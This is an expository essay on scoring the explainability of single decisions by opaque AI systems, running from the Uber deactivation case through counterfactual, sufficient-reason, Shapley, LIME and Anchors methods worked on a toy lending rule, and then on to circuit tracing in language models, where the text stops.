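# Measuring the explainability of individual decisions made by opaque AI systems

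## Opaque systems and what it means to explain one decision

Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use AI systems to make decisions about individual people, or to advise the staff who make them. A decision here means one output for one input, such as the refusal of one loan applicant or the flag on one scan. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the person affected, and often the staff who run the system, cannot follow how the input led to the output. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain such decisions, and some try to measure how good the explanations are. An explainability score is a numerical measure of this kind, given to one decision under a stated definition of explanation. The field has not settled on a definition. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, found no consensus on how to measure the quality of an explanation, and no rigorous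 account of what it means to "explain" or "understand".

Mostowy begins with a man who had driven for Uber for two years when the company closed his account. The details come from the driver himself, in the BBC's *Uber sued by drivers over 'automated robo-firing'*. He had a customer rating of 4.94. One day he could not log in to the app, and customer support told him he had engaged in fraudulent activities. Over the next year and a half he contacted Uber more than 50 times and offered to travel abroad to meet the team in charge of his case, but nobody told him what the alleged fraud was. Uber also reported him to Transport for London, the city's licensing authority, which asked him to respond in writing and then let him keep his licence.

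Uber denied that software had dismissed anyone, and told the BBC that specialists had reviewed each case by hand. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of a Dutch first-instance ruling on such dismissals, reports that software detects potentially fraudulent behaviour and that two employees must agree before Uber deactivates the account. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the appeal court found that the human reviews were only symbolic, and that Uber could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Six months later the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

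Uber gave the driver a reason of sorts, but not an explanation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) distinguishes the two. If a bank tells an applicant that the algorithm returned a "no", that may well be a reason why the loan fell through, but it explains about as much as "because I said so" does to a child who wants more candy. On the paper's account, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, puts the hearer in a position to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. "Fraudulent activities" fails the second condition whether or not it was true, because the driver could not dispute a fact, correct a record or change his conduct with only those two words.

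### Where opacity comes from, and for whom

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. They call for different remedies. The drivers' union claims that Uber refused to give Transport for London further details on the grounds that they would compromise its security. A court can end that kind of secrecy with an order. If Uber had handed over its source code, technical illiteracy might still have kept the driver from understanding it, and he would then have needed an expert.

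An order or an expert does little to reduce opacity that comes from scale. Mostowy gives the example of a small neural network that reads one handwritten digit. It has 784 input units, one for each pixel, then two layers of 16 units and a final layer of ten, one for each digit. Every unit after the first layer adds up the signals from all units in the layer before, each multiplied by a weight, and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. The network therefore has 12,960 weights and 42 thresholds, all set by a training procedure that adjusted them example by example until the errors stopped falling. Someone could print out all 13,002 numbers and still have no idea why the network mistook a particular 7 for a 1. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that the values interact in ways that make their joint effect nearly impossible to predict, and that the patterns a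 network has learned often do not correspond to individual values. Some authors argue that for certain decisions no method will ever remove this kind of opacity.

Opacity is also relative to a person. The standard definition comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Zednik applies the definition to machine learning, with the example of a bank that uses a system to estimate the risk of a loan. The teller who enters the data must know the format for a date of birth. The back-office employee must know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. An examiner wants to find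 out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. The developer needs to know the internal variables because she would have to change them. The applicant wants to know which facts about him counted. Any of these people may know all they need to while the others do not, and a list of parameters would not help most of them.

The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is a weak spot in Humphreys's definition, as Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through*. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist may well know them all, and then the simulation is not opaque. If it is divided into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Letting the agent's interests decide what is relevant doesn't help, because a process would then not be opaque to anyone who didn't care about it. Beisbart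 instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is more convenient for scoring because it allows for degrees of opacity. It need not displace Zednik's point, since the same decision can be harder for one person to understand than for another.

### One lender and one refusal

The remaining distinctions are easier to see in a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has sufficient income (I = 1) and either no past default (D = 1) or some collateral (C = 1). The approval rule is I and (D or C). Suppose also that all eight combinations of these values are equally likely.

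| I (income) | D (no past default) | C (collateral) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The applicant has I = 1, D = 0 and C = 0, meaning that she earns enough, has defaulted before, and has nothing to pledge as collateral. The lender refuses her. The system is opaque to her in Humphreys's sense because she has seen only this one refusal and doesn't know the rule, though it would not be opaque to someone who did. Because the rule is so simple, we know how the system decides and can check any proposed explanation against it. Nobody can do this with a deployed neural network.

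Explaining the lender's system and explaining her refusal are different tasks. In the usual terms, which Mostowy reports, a global explanation covers the logic of a whole model and a local explanation covers the logic of one decision. His example is the FICO score, which many American lenders use to judge credit. FICO publishes the weight of each factor, including 35 percent for payment history, 30 percent for amounts owed and 15 percent for the length of the credit history. These weights are global, and a consumer who knows them still does not know what lowered her own score. To find out, she would have to vary her own record, for example by removing a few late payments, and see how the score changed. There is a similar distinction in law between general information about how a system works and an account of a single decision after the fact. Lawyers disagree about whether European data protection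 law guarantees an account of a single decision.

In the lender's case, a global account of the system is quite different from an explanation of this one decision. Nobody gets a loan without sufficient income, so a global account would put income first. But income played no part in this applicant's refusal. She had enough, and with less she would also have been refused. A letter correctly stating that income is the most important factor in the lender's decisions would lead her to look for a better-paid job, which would not get her the loan.

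Such a letter would also be easy to believe. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what actually produced the decision. Mostowy describes an image classifier that won a competition before researchers realised that it detected boats by the presence of water, trains by their tracks and horses by a copyright watermark. If someone had explained why it correctly identified a boat by pointing to the hull and the mast, readers would have believed the explanation even though it was false, while the faithful explanation, that there was water in the picture, would have sounded like a mistake.

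Several of the qualities that people look for in an explanation favour plausibility, which can conflict with truthfulness. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) collects the traits of a human-friendly explanation from earlier literature, including both truthfulness and consistency with prior belief. No explanation of the boat classifier can have both traits unless the reader already suspected that it relied on the water. Besold and Uckelman allow an explanation to be only approximately true, which seems right for ordinary purposes, since a complete account would be useless to most people who ask. They also remark that people are good at inventing rationalisations for their decisions afterwards, and that we do not generally accept these as adequate explanations. Anyone designing a score has to choose a number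 for how much approximation to allow before an explanation becomes a rationalisation.

### Scoring an explanation and scoring a decision

Islam and colleagues offer an early attempt at such a number. They start from the old psychological finding that people can handle about seven pieces of information at a time, and they let the score fall as the pieces multiply:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1}{N_i} + \frac{w_2}{N_o} + w_3(1 - R)$$

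Here $N_i$ is the number of pieces of information that go into the model, $N_o$ is the number that appear in the explanation, and $R$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the interaction among them. The three weights sum to 1 and are equal by default. Across individual decisions, the first term stays fixed and the other two vary.

The formula is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for whether the explanation is true. A false explanation that the applicant's income was too low has an $N_o$ of 1, while the correct explanation, that she has a past default and no collateral, has an $N_o$ of 2. If interaction is no stronger in the false explanation, it gets the higher score. Islam and colleagues list fidelity, meaning how well an explanation approximates the model's prediction, as a separate property from comprehensibility, and they present the formula as a proxy for studies with people. Still,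 the formula measures brevity, so faithfulness has to be measured another way.

There is a second difficulty, which would remain if the formula were perfect. A number of this kind belongs to the explanation that somebody happened to produce. It does not yet belong to the decision. If a tool cites the applicant's income and earns a low score for it, the fault lies with the tool, because a short and faithful explanation of her refusal exists. Explainability is best defined, then, as a property of the decision: the highest score that any admissible explanation of it could reach. In symbols,

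$$E(x) = \max_{e \in A} \; s(e, x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $A$ is the set of admissible explanations and $s(e, x)$ is the score of explanation $e$ for the decision on $x$.

One good explanation is therefore enough to show that a decision is explainable to at least that degree, but bad explanations, however many, show nothing about the maximum unless there is reason to think the search was thorough. An exhaustive search is possible with eight input combinations but not with a large network. A low score for a large network may reflect only a poor method of explanation, unless someone can prove that no admissible explanation does better.

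The score depends on which explanations are admissible. If a complete copy of the system were admissible, every decision would have a perfectly faithful explanation, and the score would be useless. If an explanation could mention only one feature, the correct explanation of the applicant's refusal would be excluded because it needs two, and her refusal would score as less explainable although nothing about it had changed. Anyone who reports a score must therefore state which explanations were admissible. That choice depends partly on the definition of explanation, such as whether an explanation should give the facts that were enough for the refusal or the changes that would have reversed it. It also depends on the audience, because an examiner can use a table of eight rows that an applicant may not want to read.

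The level of access also has to be specified. The applicant has only one row of the table. An outsider with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. If the lender lets him choose the inputs, he can reconstruct the whole table by submitting eight test applications. If he must wait for whatever applications come in, he may never see some rows. White-box access is access to a model's parameters and internal activity, or in this case to the rule itself, and it makes the test applications unnecessary. The Uber driver had less access than any of these people, because he knew the output and could only guess at the inputs.

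The last choice is which comparison cases to use. Saying that a feature made a difference implies something about other cases where it was present or absent, and a score usually counts or weights those cases. The table treats them as equally likely for convenience. Collateral might be rare among real applicants, in which case a past default would nearly determine the decision by itself, and a one-feature explanation would look much better than it does in the table. Neither weighting is wrong, but an institution that chooses one after seeing the results can choose the more flattering one. The same is true of the definition, the audience and the access, so all four choices need to be made in advance.

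The main views of explanation differ over these choices. On the simplest view, inputs and outputs are enough, and an explanation is good if it correctly identifies the features that determined the decision or the changes that would have reversed it. Others argue that an explanation must account for the internal computation, since two systems can compute the same answers differently. A third group tests the recipient's understanding, scoring an explanation by what that person can predict or do after receiving it. Because language models produce text, some people have proposed that a system can report its own reasons, either in the reasoning it writes before an answer or in reply to a later question. Others hold that some decisions have no faithful explanation that a person could understand, so no method can score highly on them.

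## The view that inputs and outputs are enough

The simplest view of explanation is that a model's inputs and outputs are enough to answer what people usually ask about a decision. A refused loan applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal and what would have to change for her to get the loan. Both answers concern how the model's output depends on the facts in her file, which someone can discover by changing those facts and observing the output, without examining the model's internals.

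Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue for this view from the position of the person affected. An explanation can help her understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they hold that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have approved her at £45,000. If the bank has her income wrong, she knows which record to dispute and doesn't have to check everything the bank holds about her. If the figure is right, she can judge whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again. The explanation reveals very little of the bank's model, so trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold it. An explanation of this kind would have helped the Uber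 driver, because it would have had to name the recorded facts behind the accusation.

They also argue, drawing on the theory of knowledge, that a counterfactual is a real explanation and not just useful advice. If someone holds a belief but would give it up if a certain fact were different, that fact explains why she holds it. This is true even when the belief is foolish, as when someone trusts a colleague because he is a Capricorn. Likewise, a counterfactual about a lender's decision describes what the decision depends on, whether or not that has anything to do with repaying loans.

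Tests on inputs can also uncover things nobody suspected. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. They deleted words from individual posts and found that the classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Examining the model's internals would not obviously have been quicker, given how little a printout of the digit-reading network's weights reveals.

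### The nearest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation states that the system returned its output because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a specified different output if those variables had taken specified other values and everything else had stayed the same. Many such statements are usually true of one decision. Wachter and colleagues prefer those that change as little as possible, so they need a measure of distance. Starting from the original input $x$, they look for an alternative $x'$ that minimises

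$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ is the model, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance. The first term penalises a result that misses the desired output, and the search raises $\lambda$ until the miss is small enough. For $d$ they suggest adding up the absolute changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data. A change of £1,000 then counts for little if incomes vary widely. This measure also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

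The person who receives the result needs no access to the model, but whoever searches for the result needs some. Wachter and colleagues searched with the same kind of optimiser that trains a neural network, which uses the model's gradients. An outsider who can only choose inputs and see outputs would have to search by trial and error.

One of their experiments shows how much a test from outside can reveal and how much its results depend on the distance measure. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance test score, using data known to produce bias against black students. They then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. When they repeated the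 search with the weighted distance, using the same network and students, it left the grade averages alone and changed the test scores, and for both black students it also changed their race to white. The weighted-distance results are evidence that the predictions depended on race. The researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant.

They also acknowledge other limits. The nearest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter, so they recommend giving several counterfactuals. She may also be unable to change one fact without changing others. For example, a new career might raise her income and shorten her time in the job. With photographs, the smallest change that reverses a classification is often too faint for a person to notice. The result is not quite a possible photograph, and a counterfactual has to describe a case that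 could occur as well as one that is close to the original.

### Enough to refuse, enough to reverse

If distance is simply the number of features changed, there are exact definitions that a small case can illustrate. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish two questions, "what is enough to justify this prediction?" and "what must change to flip it?". A sufficient reason answers the question about what is enough. It is a set $S$ of features that, held at their actual values, keeps the decision the same whatever the other features are:

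$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

The notation means that the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ while the rest take theirs from some other input $z$. A contrastive reason answers the question about change. It is a set $S$ of features that someone can change so that the decision changes:

$$f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some } z$$

Under both definitions, a qualifying set can include unnecessary items, so the natural score is the size of the smallest qualifying set. Finding that set is trivial with eight rows but can be very hard for a large network.

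The lender approves when I and (D or C) hold, and the applicant has I = 1, D = 0 and C = 0. Fixing D = 0 and C = 0 guarantees a refusal at either level of income, but if either one can vary, an approval is possible. The smallest sufficient reason for her refusal is therefore the past default together with the lack of collateral, and its size is 2. Her smallest contrastive reason has size 1, because either a clean record or collateral would be enough to get her the loan. Changing only her income would not reverse the refusal.

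When features have more than two values, contrastive reasons are less informative than counterfactuals because they list which features to change but not which new values would work. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a classifier that gives a positive result for a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Weight and blood type together form a contrastive reason. The result would change if she were underweight with type O, but not if she were underweight with type AB. A related problem arises when a system has more than two outcomes. An applicant who gets a small loan and wants a large one may receive a contrastive reason that leads to a refusal, since a refusal is also a change in the decision. Darwiche solves this by treating the small loan and the refusal as a single outcome when searching, so the only possible change is to the large loan.

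A sufficient reason can be short and correct and still look absurd. Darwiche reports one for a neural network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 pixels. The network would answer "zero" for any image in which three particular pixels were white, whatever the other 253 looked like. This explanation has perfect fidelity to the model's outputs and very little plausibility, but it is still useful to someone examining the network.

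More often, the complaint about sufficient reasons is that they are too long, because a single exceptional case can force another feature into the set. The probabilistic version tolerates exceptions. It requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features vary:

$$\Pr\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \geq \delta$$

The table gives these probabilities for the applicant, with all eight combinations equally likely.

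| Values held fixed | Probability of refusal | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| I = 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| D = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| I = 1, D = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| I = 1, C = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D = 0, C = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

If only the past default is fixed, the lender still refuses with probability 3/4. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the past default as the whole explanation, but a threshold of 0.8 would not. A threshold of 0.6 would accept an explanation that mentions no features, because the lender refuses five in eight of all applicants. Any sensible threshold must therefore exceed the overall refusal rate.

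The table also shows that fixing more features can lower the probability. Adding her sufficient income to the past default reduces it from 3/4 to 1/2. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which, because of this, the obvious way of shortening an explanation, removing features one at a time, fails. Removing any one of three features takes the probability below the threshold, so the search stops, even though removing all three would not.

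The probabilities also depend on the choice of comparison cases. If only one applicant in ten had collateral, and the features remained independent, a past default alone would preserve the refusal with 95 percent probability.

### Dividing the refusal among the features

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the best-known way of choosing the numbers. Imagine learning the applicant's facts one at a time and noting how each one moves the probability of approval. The movement depends on what is already known, so the method averages over every order in which the facts could arrive, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) sets out. Before anything is known the probability is 3/8, and once everything is known it is 0. The six orders give these movements:

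| Order | I | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, C | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| I, C, D | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| D, I, C | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| D, C, I | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| C, I, D | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| C, D, I | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

In the order I, D, C, for instance, the probability rises from 3/8 to 3/4 once her income is known, then falls to 1/2 with the default and to 0 with the lack of collateral. The averages add up to −3/8, the change from the baseline to her outcome.

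Lundberg and Lee built a family of methods called SHAP on these values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) summarises their main theoretical argument, which is that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent feature must get zero (missingness), and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before (consistency). This is a good argument for using Shapley values to divide a result into shares, but it does not show that the applicant needs shares. A clean record would get her the loan, but the value of −7/24 for her past default could be misread as meaning that it would improve her chances by about 29 percentage points. Income gets +5/24 because it helped her relative to an unknown applicant, even though it plays no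 part in the smallest sufficient reason and could not have reversed the refusal.

### Building explanations from queries

The calculations so far relied on the full table. Nobody has such a table for a deployed model, so several methods build explanations from a limited number of queries. They all need black-box access that lets the examiner choose the inputs.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one near one input. It first describes the input in terms a person can follow, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image. It then creates altered versions by randomly switching off some of these components, and runs the opaque model on each. It weights each version by its closeness to the original, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the region. Finally, it selects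 a limited number of components and fits a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs, counting errors on close cases more heavily, and the coefficients of this sum are the explanation. On a laptop, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 altered versions took less than three seconds, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

The width of the region greatly affects the explanation even for the lender. Suppose each component records whether an altered application keeps one of the applicant's actual values, and the surrogate predicts approval. If the region is so wide that all eight combinations count equally, keeping her income gets a coefficient of +3/4, and keeping her default record or her lack of collateral gets −1/4 each. If it is so narrow that only single changes matter, the coefficients become 0, −1 and −1. The wide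 version describes the lender's general policy, while the narrow version describes what would reverse her refusal. If LIME could include only one component, the wide version would give her income, so the explanation of her refusal would be a fact in her favour.

KernelSHAP uses the same idea to estimate Shapley values. It picks subsets of features to keep, obtains the model's output with the others removed, and fits a weighted sum. The difference lies in the weights. In the formula that *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives, a subset that keeps $k$ of $M$ features has a weight proportional to

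$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The formula has no finite value when $k$ is 0 or $M$, so the fit must match the baseline and the actual output exactly. With three features, the other six subsets all get the same weight. Fitting a weighted sum to the approval probabilities in the earlier table then gives the correct values, +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) reports that fitting all the values together achieves similar accuracy with fewer queries than estimating them one by one. The method simplifies the estimates by assuming that features are independent, but income and collateral rarely are.

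These attributions are correct as Shapley values, but the weighted sum behind them approximates the lender poorly. It gets all six intermediate probabilities wrong. For someone known only to have a past default and no collateral, it predicts an approval probability of −5/24, which is impossible. The conditions that single out Shapley values do not require the sum to predict the model's behaviour on other inputs.

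*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses a weakness in LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. A LIME explanation does not show where it stops applying. In one of the paper's examples, the word "not" counts towards a positive verdict in "not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect the same effect in "not good". Anchors instead produces rules with explicit conditions. A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The search starts from an empty rule, tries adding each available condition, and queries the model on random cases that satisfy each candidate. It uses most of its queries on the candidates whose precision is hardest to tell apart, keeps the one with the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the estimate is reliable enough to conclude that precision has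 reached a target, which is 95 percent in the paper.

For the applicant, the empty rule has a precision of 5/8. Adding D = 0 or C = 0 raises it to 3/4, while adding I = 1 lowers it to 1/4. If the search breaks the tie in favour of D = 0, adding C = 0 then gives a precision of 1, and the search stops with the rule "past default and no collateral", which has a coverage of 1/4. An anchor is thus a probabilistic sufficient reason estimated from queries. On real data from a lending website, the method explained one prediction of a bad loan with the rule that the FICO score was 649 or less. Another rule, for a prediction of rearrest, included the conditions "male" and "black", the kind of finding an examiner would want.

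### Testing an explanation by removing features

The usual way to check an explanation from such a tool is to test inputs again. If the explanation names the features that mattered, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. The false letter about the applicant's income fails both tests. Varying her income while holding everything else fixed never changes the refusal, and holding only her income fixed preserves the refusal with probability 1/4. The correct explanation passes both, since varying the default and the collateral reverses the refusal with probability 3/4, and holding only those two fixed preserves it with certainty. With LIME, one can similarly estimate the surrogate's faithfulness by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs on the altered cases.

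"Removing" a feature needs a definition, because most models require a value for every input. The tests above averaged over the possible values. In the version of KernelSHAP that *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes, removal means setting the feature to zero. The applicant's default record and collateral are already zero, so every query returns a refusal and all three features get an attribution of 0. For images, LIME greys out the removed patches, while Anchors covers them with part of another picture. In some images from the Anchors experiments, pieces of a dog appear underwater or in the sky, and the network still classifies the image as a beagle with more than 90 percent confidence. This may show which parts of the dog the network relies on, or only how it behaves on pictures it will never receive in use.

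People also test whether an explanation is stable, meaning that it stays much the same when someone reruns the method with new random samples, adjusts its settings, or applies it to a nearly identical input. Ribeiro and colleagues say that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise, but its explanations can still change with the width of the region, as the lender's case shows. Wachter and colleagues found the same problem with a curve that depends on a single variable. As they widened the region, the best-fitting straight line changed from rising to falling, so a person following one explanation would increase the value and a person following another would reduce it. When they used the lines to look for a score of −10, the closest local fit predicted that score at a point where the true score was 91.5.

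This kind of instability is a reason to distrust a method, but being stable is not evidence that a method is faithful. A tool that named income as the cause of every refusal would be stable even if many refusals had other causes. A faithful tool must sometimes give very different explanations for similar applicants, because the grounds for the decision differ.

### How fidelity can come from a smaller region

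The dependence on region size suggests that a score should state the size explicitly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat a local explanation as a pair, a region $R$ around the input and a simple classifier $g$ that imitates the model there. They define local loss as the share of cases in the region on which the two disagree, and local mass as the share of all cases that fall inside it:

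$$\text{loss} = \Pr\big(g(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R\big), \qquad \text{mass} = \Pr(x' \in R)$$

Take the crudest possible surrogate for the lender, one that always refuses.

| Region around the applicant | Local loss | Local mass |
|---|---|---|
| all applications | 3/8 | 1 |
| D = 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| D = 0, C = 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| the applicant alone | 0 | 1/8 |

The surrogate stays the same, but its loss falls from 3/8 to 0 as the region shrinks. In the last row its score is perfect, but all she can learn from it is that the lender refused her. Anyone who reports only local loss can get perfect fidelity for any decision by any system by shrinking the region. Reporting the mass as well makes this visible, because "past default and no collateral" has the same loss with twice the mass.

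Mass cannot simply replace loss as the score. A region that covers everything has the highest possible mass, and a surrogate that was accurate there could replace the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say the ideal mass is unclear, and they treat mass as a property of an explanation, not a measure of its quality. A practical score only needs to fix one of the two quantities in advance and compare explanations on the other. Anchors fixes a target for precision and prefers rules with higher coverage. When the surrogate always repeats the original decision, precision is one minus the local loss and coverage is the local mass.

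Mass also shrinks quickly as explanations get longer. If the features are independent and evenly split, each extra condition halves it, and a rule with ten conditions applies to fewer than one case in a thousand. Outsiders who want to check such a rule will rarely see a second case to which it applies. Shapley values avoid this trade-off only because they do not fit the definition. They have no clear region or local classifier, and therefore no local loss to report.

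### Why the scores can rank decisions differently

A second applicant shows how far the scores can diverge. He has too little income, a past default and no collateral (I = 0, D = 0, C = 0), and the lender also refuses him.

| Score | First applicant (1, 0, 0) | Second applicant (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | D and C (size 2) | I (size 1) |
| Smallest contrastive reason | D, or C (size 1) | I with D, or I with C (size 2) |
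| Highest probability of refusal from one fixed feature | 3/4 | 1 |
| Shapley values for I, D, C | +5/24, −7/24, −7/24 | −5/24, −1/12, −1/12 |
| Largest mass with zero loss for "always refuse" | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The last row counts only regions that result from fixing some of the applicant's own values. If shorter explanations are better, his refusal is more explainable than hers by the sufficiency test, since one fact settles it, but hers is more explainable by the contrastive test, since one change reverses it. Neither ranking is mistaken. Low income was enough to refuse him, so a clean record alone would not get him the loan.

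The word "smallest" is also ambiguous. The second applicant's income is a sufficient reason for his refusal, but so are his default and lack of collateral together, and neither of those two can be dropped. Bassan and colleagues call a sufficient reason subset-minimal if nothing can be dropped from it, and cardinally minimal if it has the smallest possible size. A tool that looks only for a subset-minimal reason could give his refusal a size of 1 or 2, depending on the order in which it drops features.

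Shapley values give no ranking until someone reduces them to a single number. One option is the largest contribution's share of the total, ignoring signs. This is 7/19 for her and 5/9 for him, which agrees with the sufficiency ranking, but a different reduction could disagree with it. Combining scores does not settle the question either. Adding the sizes of the smallest sufficient and contrastive reasons gives 3 for both applicants, which hides the fact that she was one change away from a loan and he was two changes away.

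The choice must depend on what the person asking wants to do. Someone who hopes to reapply needs the contrastive reason, preferably with values she can reach. An examiner who suspects that the lender ignores most of the file would learn more from the sufficient reason. Each of these scores depends only on the lender's eight answers and on how common the eight kinds of applicant are, so another system that reached the same answers differently would receive the same scores. Defenders of the view can accept this, because the difference would not change which facts the applicant should dispute or what she would have to do to get the loan.

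## The view that the internal computation must be accounted for

Suppose two lenders both follow the approval rule I and (D or C), so they give the same answer to all eight kinds of applicant. The first lender's program checks income first and stops if it is too low. The second lender's program checks the credit record and collateral first, and stops if the applicant has neither a clean record nor collateral. Both lenders refuse a man with low income, a past default and no collateral. The first refuses him because of his income, and its program never reads his credit record, while the second refuses him because of his default and lack of collateral, and its program never reads his income.

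Every score based on inputs and outputs is the same for these two refusals, but "your income was too low" is a faithful explanation only at the first lender. Nobody could discover this difference from the table of answers, even with all eight rows. On this view, an explanation has to describe the computation, and a score has to measure how well the explanation does so.

The difference does not affect what the man should do next, as long as the table covers every case that matters. If a new law let applicants withhold their credit records, the first program could still refuse him, while the second would reach a missing value and might do anything. Nobody can test a large model on all its possible inputs, so two models that agree on every tested case may disagree on an untested one. Knowing how each model computes its answers helps predict where they will disagree.

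Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made a prediction of this kind about GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied sentences that introduce two people and break off as one gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They traced the answer to 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, and concluded that these heads suppress whichever name has already appeared twice. They therefore predicted that an extra sentence repeating Mary's name would confuse the model. Adding one raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 preferred "John" from 0.7 percent to 23 percent, while an extra sentence repeating John's name gave 0.4 percent. The researchers concede that, with enough effort, someone could have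 found this weakness without the internal account.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decision being explained is one such token. Each layer of the model contains attention heads and a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the MLPs with something easier to interpret, a method that requires white-box access.

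**Training a replacement.** The replacement is a second network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a very large stock of internal features, only a few of which are active at once. (An internal feature is a unit inside this network, unlike the input features of the loan example.) At layer $\ell$ it computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

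where $x^{\ell}$ is the information the model carries at that layer, $a^{\ell}$ holds the features' activations, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both inaccurate estimates and the use of many features. Because a feature can contribute to every later layer, Ameisen and colleagues call the network a cross-layer transcoder. Their largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it took over from all the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which did not include prompts where the model was already confident.

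A substitute model that matches the original only half the time is not enough to explain a particular decision. The researchers therefore run the original model on the prompt they want to explain, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other), and hold them fixed in the substitute. At each layer, they also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These corrections make the output match the original exactly, however bad the features are, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

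**Building the graph.** An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely outputs. It also has error nodes, which stand for the amounts the researchers added back. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

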